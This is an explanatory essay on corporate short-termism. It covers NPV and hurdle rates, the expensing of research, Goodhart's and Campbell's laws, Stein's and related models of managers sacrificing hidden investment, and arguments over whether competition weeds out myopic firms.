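# Managerial short-termism and the competitive pressure to optimize measurable results

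## What corporate short-termism is and how it could be detected

Corporate short-termism, or managerial myopia, means choosing what raises a firm's near-term measured results over an available option that is worth more in the long run. A typical case would be a company that cuts good research to reach a quarterly profit figure. In a column summarising his 2014 study *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, the economist Terry traces the worry back to Alfred Marshall, who in 1890 compared people to children who pick the plums out of a pudding to eat first. By the 1990s, critics were linking short-termism to national decline. Laverty (1996) recounts in *Economic ''short-termism''* their claim that American firms were losing to foreign rivals because their managers could not or would not invest for the long run.

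Sceptics reply that a firm that gives up valuable projects makes its owners poorer, so investors and rivals have good reason to stop it. Research has not settled the question. Wiersema, Koo and colleagues reviewed a large literature in *Corporate Short-Termism* and found that understanding of the causes and consequences was still fragmented. The question is hard to settle largely because short-termism looks, from outside the firm, almost exactly like several kinds of sensible management.

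### A project that lowers this year's profit and is still worth doing

"Worth more in the long run" has a standard meaning in finance. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. The net present value (NPV) of a project is therefore today's value of its future returns, minus its cost:

NPV = −C + R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + …

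Here C is the cost now, R₁ is the first year's return, R₂ the second's, and so on. The discount rate, r, is what investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. A project with a positive NPV leaves the owners richer, so it is worth doing.

Suppose a research programme costs $10 million this year and then brings in $4 million a year for four years, and that investors can earn 10% on investments of similar risk. The four returns are worth $3.64, $3.31, $3.01 and $2.73 million today, or about $12.7 million in total, so the programme's net present value (NPV) is about $2.7 million. But it lowers this year's profit by $10 million. A manager who rejects it for that reason gives up about $2.7 million of the owners' wealth to report $10 million more profit this year.

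But a firm might drop the same programme for good reasons. The research may be so risky that investors would rightly want a 25% return. At that rate the four returns are worth only $9.4 million and the NPV is about minus $0.6 million. Firms usually express this judgement as a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which they will accept a project, and this programme fails any hurdle rate above roughly 22%. A high hurdle rate is a symptom of short-termism only when it exceeds what the risk justifies, for instance because the people in control are more impatient than the capital market as a whole. In a model presented on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, raising impatient shareholders' discount rate by one percentage point lowers the firm's total value by about 2.5%, and lenders lose proportionally more than shareholders do.

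The programme may instead be a bad investment. If it would bring in $3 million a year instead of $4 million, its NPV at a 10% discount rate is about minus $0.5 million, and cancelling it is good management. An outsider sees the same $10 million cut to the research budget in both cases.

Honest error is even harder to distinguish from short-termism. A manager may cancel a good project because they expect it to return $3 million when it would have returned $4 million, without any bias towards the short run. Managers also make the opposite mistake and overvalue their own long-term projects because they are attached to them. Short-termist decisions should cluster in the weeks before a profit report, or in firms whose profit is slightly below what investors expect, while there is no particular reason for honest mistakes to do so.

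Short-termism may come from how a firm works rather than from anyone's character. Wiersema and colleagues define it as a managerial preference, but Laverty (2004), in *Managerial myopia or systemic short‐termism?*, used a survey to look inside firms and found promise in explanations based on culture, processes and routines. Firms in his study were less likely to undervalue the long term where people trusted that they could survive a short-term setback. If a budgeting routine rejects every project that doesn't pay back within two years, the firm can lose good projects even when all its managers are patient.

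### Why a manager would care about this year's profit

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and its price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn. Boards commonly pay senior managers partly in shares, or in options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), so that managers gain when the owners gain. If the share price always reflected the full value of the research programme, such pay would encourage a manager to go ahead with it. The economists Michael Jensen and Jeremy Stein disagreed about whether a well-functioning stock market leaves any room for short-termism.

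Buyers of shares cannot inspect most projects, so they rely heavily on published accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires public companies to report every quarter, although in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) it proposed letting them report every six months instead. Between reports, analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of each company's profit. Their consensus becomes the earnings target, which the firm is expected to reach. If the firm misses it, the share price may fall, reducing the value of the manager's own shares, even if the firm missed the target because of a project with a positive NPV.

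### Research, machines and reported profit

Accounting rules make research much more tempting to cut than machines or factories. When a company buys a machine or builds a factory, it records an asset and charges the cost to profit gradually over the asset's useful life (depreciation). Under American rules, companies must charge research costs to profit as they incur them ("expense" them), except for some assets they acquire for use in research, as KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains. PwC's *US GAAP*, a guide for the drug industry, gives the example of a company that pays $3 million to use another firm's technology for three years. Because the technology has no other future use, the company expenses the full $3 million at once.

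Expensing research costs at once conflicts with the ordinary principle that a firm should match costs to the revenues they help to produce. O'Reilly's *Research and Development Costs*, a textbook treatment, explains why the American standard-setters nevertheless chose this rule in 1974. Particular research spending is hard to tie to a particular product, since some research fails and some succeeds in ways nobody foresaw, and companies had been handling the problem in many different ways. Under the uniform rule, a project that is almost certain to succeed looks the same in the accounts as one that probably won't. International rules also make companies expense the research stage at once, according to aCOWtancy's *Research costs and development costs*.

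To see what this does to a manager's choices, take a firm that is heading for a profit of $95 million when analysts expect $100 million. It plans to spend $10 million on research and $10 million on a machine that will last ten years. Leaving taxes aside:

| What the firm cancels | Cash saved this year | Rise in this year's profit | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $95 million |
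| The machine | $10 million | $1 million | $96 million |
| The research | $10 million | $10 million | $105 million |

Cancelling the machine saves just as much cash but raises this year's profit by only $1 million, the year's depreciation avoided. To close the $5 million gap, the firm could cut $5 million of research or cancel $50 million of such machines. According to the same textbook, the drug maker Eli Lilly spent $3.8 billion on research in 2008, about 19% of sales, so a 5% cut would have added $190 million to that year's profit before tax.

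The rule doesn't change what the research is worth, so it matters only if somebody cares about reported profit for its own sake. Companies must disclose their total research expense, so investors can see that spending fell, but they can't see whether the abandoned projects were any good.

Managers can reach the target in two ways. Real earnings management changes the company's operations, as in the table. Accrual manipulation shifts profit between periods through accounting estimates, such as the share of customers who will fail to pay their bills, without changing the business itself. Only with real earnings management does the company directly give up the returns on research.

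### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Quarterly profit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the long-run value of the firm, which is what people want. Writers on short-termism often cite two "laws" about what happens to proxies under pressure, which make different claims.

Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England, presented his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Its printed source is *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart was thinking of central banks, which wanted to control inflation in the early 1970s. Each targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom were partly responsible, but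 the relationships broke down most for the measures that the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the sentence a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Others later broadened it to say that any measure loses its value once people turn it into a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people optimize a metric so hard that further optimization is useless or harmful.

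Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated his own law in the mid-1970s. He wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the temptation to falsify it becomes, and the more likely its use is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's original sentence. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test questions, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils knew and the teaching got worse.

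Applied to a company, Goodhart's law implies that profit will predict future value less well once managers aim at it. Accrual manipulation is enough to cause this. Campbell's second claim implies that the business itself will suffer, which requires real earnings management. Both laws are best treated as hypotheses when studying firms. Neither indicates how large the effect is, and Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal. He also thought that some official statistics, including the American cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively immune.

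### The investment that did not happen

To detect short-termism at a particular company, a researcher would want to know how much the company would have invested without the pressure to meet targets, but nobody records that number. If research spending falls from $50 million to $40 million, the accounts show the $40 million but not the reason for the fall. A manager may have cut spending to meet a target, or the company may have run out of promising research ideas.

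Comparing firms doesn't settle whether a cut in investment was short-termist. A company struggling to reach its forecast has often just seen its prospects worsen, which is a good reason to invest less. Poor results in later years also prove little, since the worse prospects may have caused both the cut and the decline.

Researchers use several methods to study the question. Theory can show that rational managers would neglect the long run under stated conditions, though not how often those conditions hold. In surveys, managers can describe abandoned projects that no published account mentions, but what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they did. In experiments, researchers can assign targets or rewards at random and so know what caused any difference, but the stakes are usually far smaller and the time spans far shorter than those a chief executive faces.

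Threshold comparisons use real firms. The formal version is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. If a university gives scholarships to everyone with 80 marks or more, students with 79 and students with 80 are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in later results between them is probably caused by the scholarship. This reasoning assumes that students can't choose which side of the cut-off they land on.

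Terry applied the idea to large US public firms between 1982 and 2010, using analysts' consensus earnings forecast as the cut-off. Unusually many firms met the forecast exactly or narrowly beat it, and unusually few narrowly missed it. Research growth at firms that just met the forecast was about 2.5% a year lower than the pattern among firms below it would suggest, while investment in buildings and equipment showed no jump. One would expect this difference from the accounting rule. But the cluster of firms at or just above the forecast suggests that many of them acted to reach it. The lower research growth is therefore better interpreted as a sign of what managers did to meet the forecast than as an effect of having met it. It also doesn't show whether the forgone research had a positive NPV.

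In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the pressure on some firms and not on others. For example, governments have imposed and withdrawn quarterly reporting at different dates, as Mondaq's *Optional Semi-Annual Reporting For All Canadian Public Companies* (2026) recounts. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose firms under a new reporting rule invested 10% of their assets before it and 8% after it, while other firms went from 9% to 8%. Comparing only the affected firms before and after the rule would suggest that it reduced investment by two percentage points, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would suggest that it had no effect. Difference-in-differences subtracts the unaffected firms' one-point fall from the affected firms' two-point fall, which gives an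 estimated reduction of one point.

That estimate is right only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. Even a sound estimate of lost investment doesn't measure lost value. As Terry points out, pressure to deliver profits can also restrain managers who overinvest to run a bigger company, and in that case some of the lost investment was not worth making.

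Aggregate data, such as national investment or the total value of the stock market, cover the whole economy and could reveal a large, lasting decline in long-run investment. But interest rates, technology and trade also affect these data, so researchers can rarely use them to show that managers' time horizons caused a change.

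## Why managers may cut good investments even when investors are not fooled

In 1986 Michael Jensen argued that an efficient stock market gives managers little reason to be short-termist. In such a market, share prices reflect the best forecast of each firm's earnings that public information allows. If a manager cancels a research programme with a net present value of $2.7 million, investors who understand the business will value the firm at $2.7 million less, however good this year's profit looks. A manager who wants a high share price should therefore keep the programme.

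In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) quotes Jensen, who blames short-termism, where it occurs, on managers who own little stock and whose pay depends on accounting profit, and on managers who misunderstand what determines share prices. On this view, managers should own more stock and watch its price more closely. In Stein's model, however, short-termism gets worse the more managers care about today's share price, even though investors are fully rational.

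The two economists differ mainly over what investors can see. In Jensen's argument, a manager who cancels a good investment loses because investors notice the cancellation. If investors see only a higher profit, they can't tell whether the firm cut a good investment or had a good year.

### Reputation and takeovers

Narayanan (1985) gave an early model of why a manager might choose quick profits over a better investment. Suppose one project earns $5 million this year and another earns $8 million in three years, which is worth about $6 million today at a 10% discount rate. Employers see the profits but not the choice. The quick project lets the manager look able now and earn a higher wage for the next three years, while the better project would postpone both. Narayanan found that the temptation to choose the quick project weakens with the manager's experience, the length of the contract and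 the riskiness of the firm. Experience and risk matter because one year's profit reveals little new about a manager whom employers already know well, or about any manager in a business where profits depend mostly on luck. A long contract delays any raise that a better reputation could bring.

Bengt Holmström had analysed such career concerns more generally in a 1982 paper, republished in a journal in 1999. In his simplest model, a manager's results depend on ability, effort and luck, and nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Employers pay in advance, so a manager with only one year to work would make no effort. A manager with a longer career ahead works hard because good results raise the employers' estimate of ability, and with it future pay. Employers understand this and subtract the effort they expect before judging ability. The manager still has to work hard, because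 employers would otherwise subtract the same amount from worse results and conclude that the manager's ability was low.

Economists call this signal-jamming, which means distorting a figure that others use to judge you, even though they expect the distortion and correct for it. In Holmström's model, the manager distorts the figure by doing extra work, which benefits the employer. The distortion becomes harmful if the manager improves the figure by giving up something valuable.

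The threat of a takeover can give managers a reason to cut good investments. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988), shareholders know less about the firm than its managers do. Suppose a firm is worth $100 a share, but spending on a new product has lowered this year's profit. Shareholders can't tell whether the spending or a weak business is responsible, and the price falls to $70. A raider, meaning a buyer who wants control against the managers' wishes, offers $85. The shareholders accept and lose $15 a share. To prevent this, managers may keep current profit high even at some cost to the firm. According to Stein, the size of the problem depends on shareholders' attitudes and beliefs, how much inside information raiders have, and how much managers want to stay in control.

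In the takeover model, good firms show investors that they are better than average by sacrificing some value. Stein's 1989 model has a worse result, because managers give up good investments and investors learn nothing from it.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

The 1989 model starts with natural earnings, the profit a firm would make in year t without any manipulation:

n(t) = z(t) + v(t)

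The permanent component, z, changes by a random amount each year, and each change persists. A successful new product would raise z. The transitory component, v, lasts only one year, like a fuel seller's gain from a cold winter. Neither managers nor investors can observe z and v separately.

A manager can raise this year's profit by "borrowing" an amount b from next year's, for instance by neglecting customers or selling an asset too early. Next year's profit then falls by c(b). Reported earnings are therefore

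e(t) = n(t) + b(t) − c(b(t−1))

The manager gives up the least valuable projects first, so each further dollar of borrowing costs more than the one before. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the shareholders' discount rate, and does them no harm. Each later dollar costs more and makes them poorer, so the best amount of borrowing for them is zero. Investors can't observe the amount borrowed, b.

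Investors use earnings to forecast later earnings. If this year's profit is $1 higher than they expected, they raise their forecast for every later year by a₀ dollars. The weight a₀ depends on k, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones:

a₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

If most changes in profit are temporary, k and a₀ are close to zero and investors largely ignore a single good year, whereas a₀ approaches 1 if most changes last. With k = 0.05, the square root is 0.225 and a₀ is 0.2, so investors expect $1 of unexpected profit to be followed by an extra 20 cents a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth $2 today, so the total value of the firm's shares rises by $2. In general, the rise per dollar of unexpected profit is a₀/r, where r is the discount rate.

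The manager owns shares, sells a fraction p of them at this year's price P(t), and keeps the rest. The firm pays out all its earnings as dividends. Leaving aside the size of the manager's holding, the payoff is

U = e(t) + p·P(t) + (1 − p)·e(t+1)/(1 + r)

One more dollar of borrowing raises this year's dividend by $1. It also raises the share price by a₀/r, which the manager collects on the fraction p. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), the cost of that last dollar, but the manager bears this cost only on the fraction 1 − p. The manager goes on borrowing until the gain equals the loss:

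1 + p·a₀/r = (1 − p)·c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's main result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − p)]·[1 + p·a₀/r]

Here c′(b) − 1 is the return on the best project the manager gives up, so it is the firm's hurdle rate. If the manager sells no shares, p is zero and the hurdle rate equals r, as it should.

Let r be 10%, p be 0.05 and a₀ be 0.2. The first bracket is 1.1/0.95, or about 1.158, and the second is 1.1. Their product is about 1.27, so the manager rejects any hidden project that returns less than about 27%, although shareholders would gain from anything above 10%. Even if investors ignored current profit (a₀ = 0), the hurdle rate would be about 16%, because the manager sells some shares before the cost arrives and the buyers don't know about it.

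Hurdle rates for other values, with r still at 10%, are:

| Share of stock sold (p) | a₀ = 0 | a₀ = 0.2 | a₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 17% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 47% | 83% |

These figures are illustrations, since Stein did not estimate p or k for real firms. The largest are hard to believe for ordinary companies. If the model is broadly right, managers must usually care less about today's price, or be able to hide less, than those figures assume.

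Managers may keep borrowing from future earnings even when investors know about it. Suppose a firm with natural earnings of $100 million borrows $10 million from the next year's earnings every year. If the cost of borrowing rises steadily from 10% on the first dollar to 27% on the last, this reduces the next year's earnings by about $11.87 million. The firm therefore reports 100 + 10 − 11.87 = $98.13 million. Investors know the pattern, add back $1.87 million and correctly infer natural earnings of $100 million. Each year's borrowing still costs shareholders about $0.8 million in present value.

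Suppose the manager stops borrowing. The firm now reports $88.13 million, and investors, who still expect the borrowing, infer natural earnings of $90 million. They lower their forecast by $2 million a year, and the firm's market value falls by $20 million. For simplicity, suppose also that the manager owns the whole firm and sells 5% of it each year. Stopping costs the manager $10 million in dividends and $1 million on the shares sold. It saves $11.87 million next year, which is worth $10.25 million to the manager after discounting and counting only the 95% of shares still held. Acting in the firm's interest therefore leaves the manager about $0.75 million worse off.

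Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. If investors trusted managers not to borrow, a manager could fool them by borrowing, so the trust couldn't last.

### Announced projects and hidden ones

John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that share prices rose when companies outside the oil industry announced more investment. Jensen inferred from this that the stock market was not myopic, and that managers who wanted a high share price had no reason to invest too little.

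Stein showed that the second inference doesn't follow. Suppose firms find projects with returns anywhere between 5% and 35%, all equally likely. A firm with a hurdle rate of 10% will announce projects that return 22.5% on average. A short-termist firm with a hurdle rate of 27% will announce projects that return 31% on average. Its announcements are better news, so its share price should rise more, even though it has quietly turned down every project that returns between 10% and 27%. We would expect the share price to rise whether Stein or Jensen were right, so a rise doesn't show which of them is right.

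Jensen also pointed to young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein replied that we can learn little about mature firms from such companies. A start-up's future may depend on a product that doesn't exist yet, so this year's earnings are of little use in predicting it, and a₀ is low. But a low a₀ removes only part of the problem, because a founder who is about to sell shares can still gain from a hidden cut, as the first column of the table shows.

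In the model, managers sacrifice hidden investments first. Investors can easily see whether a firm has built a new factory, but they have much more trouble telling whether it has spent extra on serving its clients, because the accounts mix that spending with ordinary operating costs. A low price can also be a hidden investment. If customers find it troublesome to change supplier, a firm may charge little now to win buyers who will stay for years. A short-termist manager would raise the price too early, and the higher margins could look like better management.

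Managers have more reason to cut spending on research than on factories, but less than on customer service. Firms expense research at once, so cutting it raises current profit, but investors can see when the total falls. A manager who wants to raise profit unnoticed would do better to cut training or customer service, which firms also expense but seldom report separately. This makes the theory hard to test, because the accounts give the least information about the spending that managers would cut first.

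Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that may have cut investment because an accounting change made losses show up in its reported profit. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen ventures. Analog recorded these stakes at cost, so the ventures' losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to include those losses, and over the next three years the resulting expenses averaged 18% of profits. New investment by the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, and was $6.1 million in 1987.

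The timing fits the theory, but this is one company, and some details don't fit. Analog's own research spending also lowered reported profit, yet it kept growing fast. The company also listed the venture expenses separately, so investors could recognise them as investments, which should have reduced the temptation to cut them.

### Why boards let managers sell shares early

In Stein's formula, the hurdle rate depends on the fraction of shares a manager will sell soon, not on the number the manager owns. Doubling the holding doubles both the gain from borrowing and the cost, so the hurdle rate stays the same. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) notes that in theories of short-termism generally, the horizon of a manager's incentives matters rather than their size. Giving managers more stock, as Jensen's argument suggests, would help only if they had to keep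 it.

Stein lists several reasons p might be above zero even for a manager who would like to keep every share. A takeover could force a sale at the market price, or the firm might need to issue new shares to pay for its investments. Cash reserves reduce the need to issue shares, and Stein suggests that they can protect good investment much as takeover defences do. He also cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies. The American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, and the Japanese ranked it last. This fits the idea that p differed between the two countries, though a ranking of objectives doesn't show what anyone invested.

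*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) explains why a board might not want to forbid its managers to sell their shares for many years. The firm needs managers to own stock so that they will look after its assets. But managers sometimes need money urgently, and shares they can't sell are worth little to them at such times. Letting them sell early makes the stock a stronger incentive, which may be worth some distortion of their investment decisions. Managers may also invest too much in the long term. In the model in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (Narayanan, 1996), managers paid only in stock do this, while those paid only in cash invest too little, and a mix of cash and restricted stock can get the balance right.

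Jensen thought that managers' complaints about the stock market were self-serving. He argued that pressure from investors stops managers from spending the owners' money on unprofitable projects they like. *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (Thakor, 2020) models a similar idea. Managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the firm for themselves, so some firms are worth more if they insist on short ones. The short project is the better choice once the owners count what the manager would take, so choosing it isn't short-termism in the harmful sense. Similarly, in the model in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), pressure to meet profit targets disciplines managers and raises firm value by about 1%.

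Stein accepts that pressure can remove waste, but he argues that investors who can't see everything a manager does can't ensure that only waste is cut. Steven Kaplan had found that firms cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a whole company largely with borrowed money. Jensen's theory predicts these cuts because the firms had been wasting money, while Stein's predicts them because the firms were now under pressure to sacrifice good projects, so the cuts alone don't show whether the lost projects were wasteful or good.

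### Jobs with measured and unmeasured tasks

Stein's manager responds to the share price. A similar problem can arise in a firm with no shares to sell, if it rewards one part of a job and can't measure another. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such jobs in 1991.

Consider a sales manager who works 40 hours a week and divides them between winning new orders, which the firm can count, and looking after existing customers, which it can't. The first 20 hours spent on either task are the most productive:

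| Task | Value per hour, first 20 hours | Value per hour after that |
|---|---|---|
| New orders (measured) | $100 | $40 |
| Existing customers (unmeasured) | $120 | $30 |

The best split is 20 hours each, which creates $2,000 of value from new orders and $2,400 from existing customers, or $4,400 in all. If the firm pays a commission on new orders, the manager earns nothing extra by looking after existing customers, so all 40 hours go into new orders. Their value rises from $2,000 to $2,800, and the firm may think the commission has worked. But total value has fallen from $4,400 to $2,800, because the firm has lost the $2,400 from existing customers, which it couldn't measure.

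A fixed salary may therefore be better than a reward for results, even if the firm can measure some of the results perfectly. This depends on what the manager would do without the commission. If a manager on a fixed salary worked only 20 hours and spent them all on existing customers, the firm would get $2,400, and the commission would be worth having. The firm could also give the two tasks to different people and pay a commission only to the one who wins orders. A chief executive's job is much harder to divide this way, because the same person decides how much to earn this year and how much to invest for later.

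### Growth or profit margins

Aghion and Stein apply the idea of competing tasks to a firm whose manager can work on increasing sales or on improving profit margins, the profit on each unit sold. Shareholders can measure both, but they don't know how able the manager is. They learn most about this from the task the manager is working hardest on. Similarly, a teacher can infer something about a pupil's ability from poor French only if the pupil has been taking French lessons.

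Investors' beliefs about a firm's strategy can be self-fulfilling. If investors believe that the firm is pursuing growth, they rationally pay more attention to its sales, which gives the manager a reason to pursue growth. The same can happen with margins if investors watch them because they believe the firm is pursuing them.

For example, suppose an hour on growth now adds 0.9 units to profit and an hour on margins adds 1, so the firm should switch to margins. Also suppose that luck and ability vary equally, that a fifth of any lucky gain carries over to next year, and that a one-unit rise in forecast profit is worth half a unit to the manager through the share price. In Aghion and Stein's formulas, investors who expect growth raise their profit forecast by about 0.61 for each extra unit of sales results but by only 0.2 for each extra unit of margins. An hour on growth is then worth 0.9 ×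 (1 + 0.5 × 0.61), or about 1.17, to the manager, while an hour on margins is worth 1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.10. The manager therefore stays with growth, although the firm would earn more from margins.

As the firm runs out of new customers, growth eventually becomes so unprofitable that the manager switches anyway. By then the change is late and abrupt, since investors start to watch margins and the manager neglects growth instead. Aghion and Stein's example is Amazon. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that the company had spent four years focused single-mindedly on growth and then just under two years almost exclusively on cutting costs. During the first period, until about the end of 1999, analysts who valued the company looked almost entirely at measures of growth. One company's history can't establish the mechanism, especially as Amazon's prospects were changing too. But the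 model shows how firms may pursue sales or user numbers too far for the same reason that others pursue quarterly profit. A fast-growing firm that loses money may therefore look far-sighted when its manager is only trying to raise the number investors are watching.

### When share prices are wrong

A recent model seems to support Jensen's view of efficient markets after all. In *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Hellwig (2026) finds that firms plan optimally if the stock market is efficient, but almost never do if it is even slightly inefficient.

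In Hellwig's model, the first shareholders decide how much to invest. They then sell the firm to new shareholders, or close it if nobody will pay a positive price. The new shareholders hire workers and collect the profit. If the price always equals the profit that the new shareholders can expect, the first shareholders gain by investing the amount that makes the firm most valuable. If it doesn't, they aim for a high price, which may require investing a different amount.

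Hellwig shows how prices could be wrong even when every trader reasons correctly. Each specialist trader has some private information about the firm, while other funds buy for unrelated reasons. The price settles where one trader is indifferent about buying. This trader relies on both private information and what the price reveals, but the two are the same at that price, so the price reflects the same information twice. Suppose the firm's prospects, the private signals and the unrelated trading all have a variance of 1. A signal one unit above average then justifies raising the forecast of the firm's prospects by half a unit, but the price reflects a rise of two-thirds of a unit. Shares therefore become too expensive after good news and too cheap after bad news.

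Suppose bad news arrives about a firm that can still expect revenue of $90 million and wages of $60 million. The firm is worth keeping open because it should earn $30 million. But if the market price reflects expected revenue of only $55 million, nobody will pay anything for the firm, and its owners close it. When the news is good, the owners can sell the firm for more than it is worth, which often leads them to invest too much at the start. Across the whole economy, however, the closures and badly directed investment reduce profits and share prices, and total investment ends up too low.

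Tying managers' pay to the share price is a doubtful remedy here too. The first shareholders could prevent the needless closures by giving the chief executive a long contract that rewards a high share price and that the new owners can't cancel. But when the market was too optimistic, the chief executive would hire too many workers to raise the price, and the loss could be greater than the gain.

Hellwig classes Stein's 1989 paper with theories that rely on psychological bias, but the investors in Stein's model are as rational as his own. The two models reach different conclusions about efficient markets because they make different assumptions:

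| | Stein (1989) | Hellwig |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A manager who sells some shares | Shareholders who sell the whole firm |
| What buyers know about investment | They can only guess at it | They price the amount actually invested |
| Share price | Correct on average | Too sensitive to news |
| Mistakes at the firm | Too little hidden investment | Needless closures, often with too much initial investment |

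In Hellwig's model, buyers take the actual investment into account, so shareholders who invest less receive a different price immediately. Jensen's argument depends on the same assumption. In Stein's model, the price depends on what investors expect the manager to have done, so if the manager secretly invests more, the price does not rise until the returns arrive. An efficient market can therefore guarantee good planning only for investments that buyers can observe.

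## Whether competition eliminates firms that neglect the long run

Investors may not notice when a manager cuts a good investment, but a firm that neglects its products and customers should eventually lose sales to rivals that look after theirs, whatever happens to its share price in the meantime. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis, which holds that competition removes firms that fail to maximize their value, even if no manager is trying to maximize it.

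### Good profits and the best possible profits

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed how selection could work without far-sighted managers. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Similarly, an economist could predict which kinds of firm would survive a rise in wages without assuming that any manager had calculated correctly.

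In 1953, Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms that happen to maximize their returns gain the resources to expand, while the others lose resources and can survive only with money from outside. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximized expected returns, because this assumption "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes Friedman's argument as the extreme form of the idea.

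Alchian's condition for survival was weaker. A firm has to make a profit, but to do that it only needs to outperform its actual rivals. If every firm in an industry neglects research, competition among them won't eliminate any of them for it.

A firm may also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So we can't infer much from a firm's lasting a century unless we know how many similar firms started.

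Managers can learn from each other, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. They copy what successful firms visibly have in common, such as a conventional mark-up. They can also use trial and error, but this fails when results have to get worse before they get better. Alchian compared a firm in this position to a near-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the pile because it would have to go down first. A firm faces the same problem when a research programme would lower its profit for three years. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that even a firm that deliberately aims at the highest NPV must decide which metrics reliably show progress towards it.

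Friedman's stronger conclusion also depends on how firms grow. Sidney Winter examined the selection argument in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971). The argument works only if profitable firms use their profits to expand, new firms with worse habits don't arrive faster than competition removes them, and the best habits remain the best when conditions change. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable habits may change with market conditions. For example, a firm that borrows heavily to expand may beat its rivals in a boom and fail in the next recession. Their simulations also showed that success made further success more likely, so an early lead could last even if it was partly luck.

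### A good investment that bankrupts the firm

Suppose two firms each have revenue of $10 million a year, costs of $8 million a year and $5 million in cash. Only one spends a further $4 million a year for three years on a better product, which would then raise its revenue to $15 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, the spending has a present value of $9.9 million and the extra revenue $37.6 million, so the investment's net present value is about $27.6 million.

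If neither firm can borrow or sell shares, its cash at the end of each year, in millions of dollars, is:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't invest | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Invests | 5 | 3 | 1 | Fails | |
| Invests, with more cash | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Invests, with more cash, but a rival cuts its price | 6 | 3 | 0 | Fails | |

The investing firm runs out of money in the third year, just before the new product would have started to pay, while the firm that passed up $27.6 million survives. An extra $1 million at the start would have been just enough to save the investing firm. But if its rival cuts its price from the first year, so that both earn only $9 million a year, the investing firm fails even with that extra money, while the rival still makes $1 million a year.

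In this example, firms survive competition by having enough cash while the investment is still costing them money. The size of the later gain doesn't affect their survival unless someone is willing to advance them money against it.

The investing firm could have avoided failure by waiting. After one more year of ordinary business, it would have had $7 million, enough to finish the project with $1 million to spare. Waiting would have lowered the NPV by only $2.5 million, to $25.1 million. A firm that postpones a good investment for this reason is behaving sensibly, although an outsider might think it short-termist. Waiting would cost much more if a rival could bring out the same product first.

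Even if the investing firm succeeds, it may take a long time to drive out its rival. Suppose it reaches the fourth year and then cuts its price so far that each firm's yearly earnings fall by $3 million. It still earns $4 million a year, while the rival loses $1 million. But the rival has saved $11 million by then, so it can last another 11 years.

### Beating a rival by earning less

The price cut in the two-firm example was costly to the rival too, but it hurt the investing firm more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this kind of unequal harm can make firms that don't maximize profit more likely to survive than firms that do.

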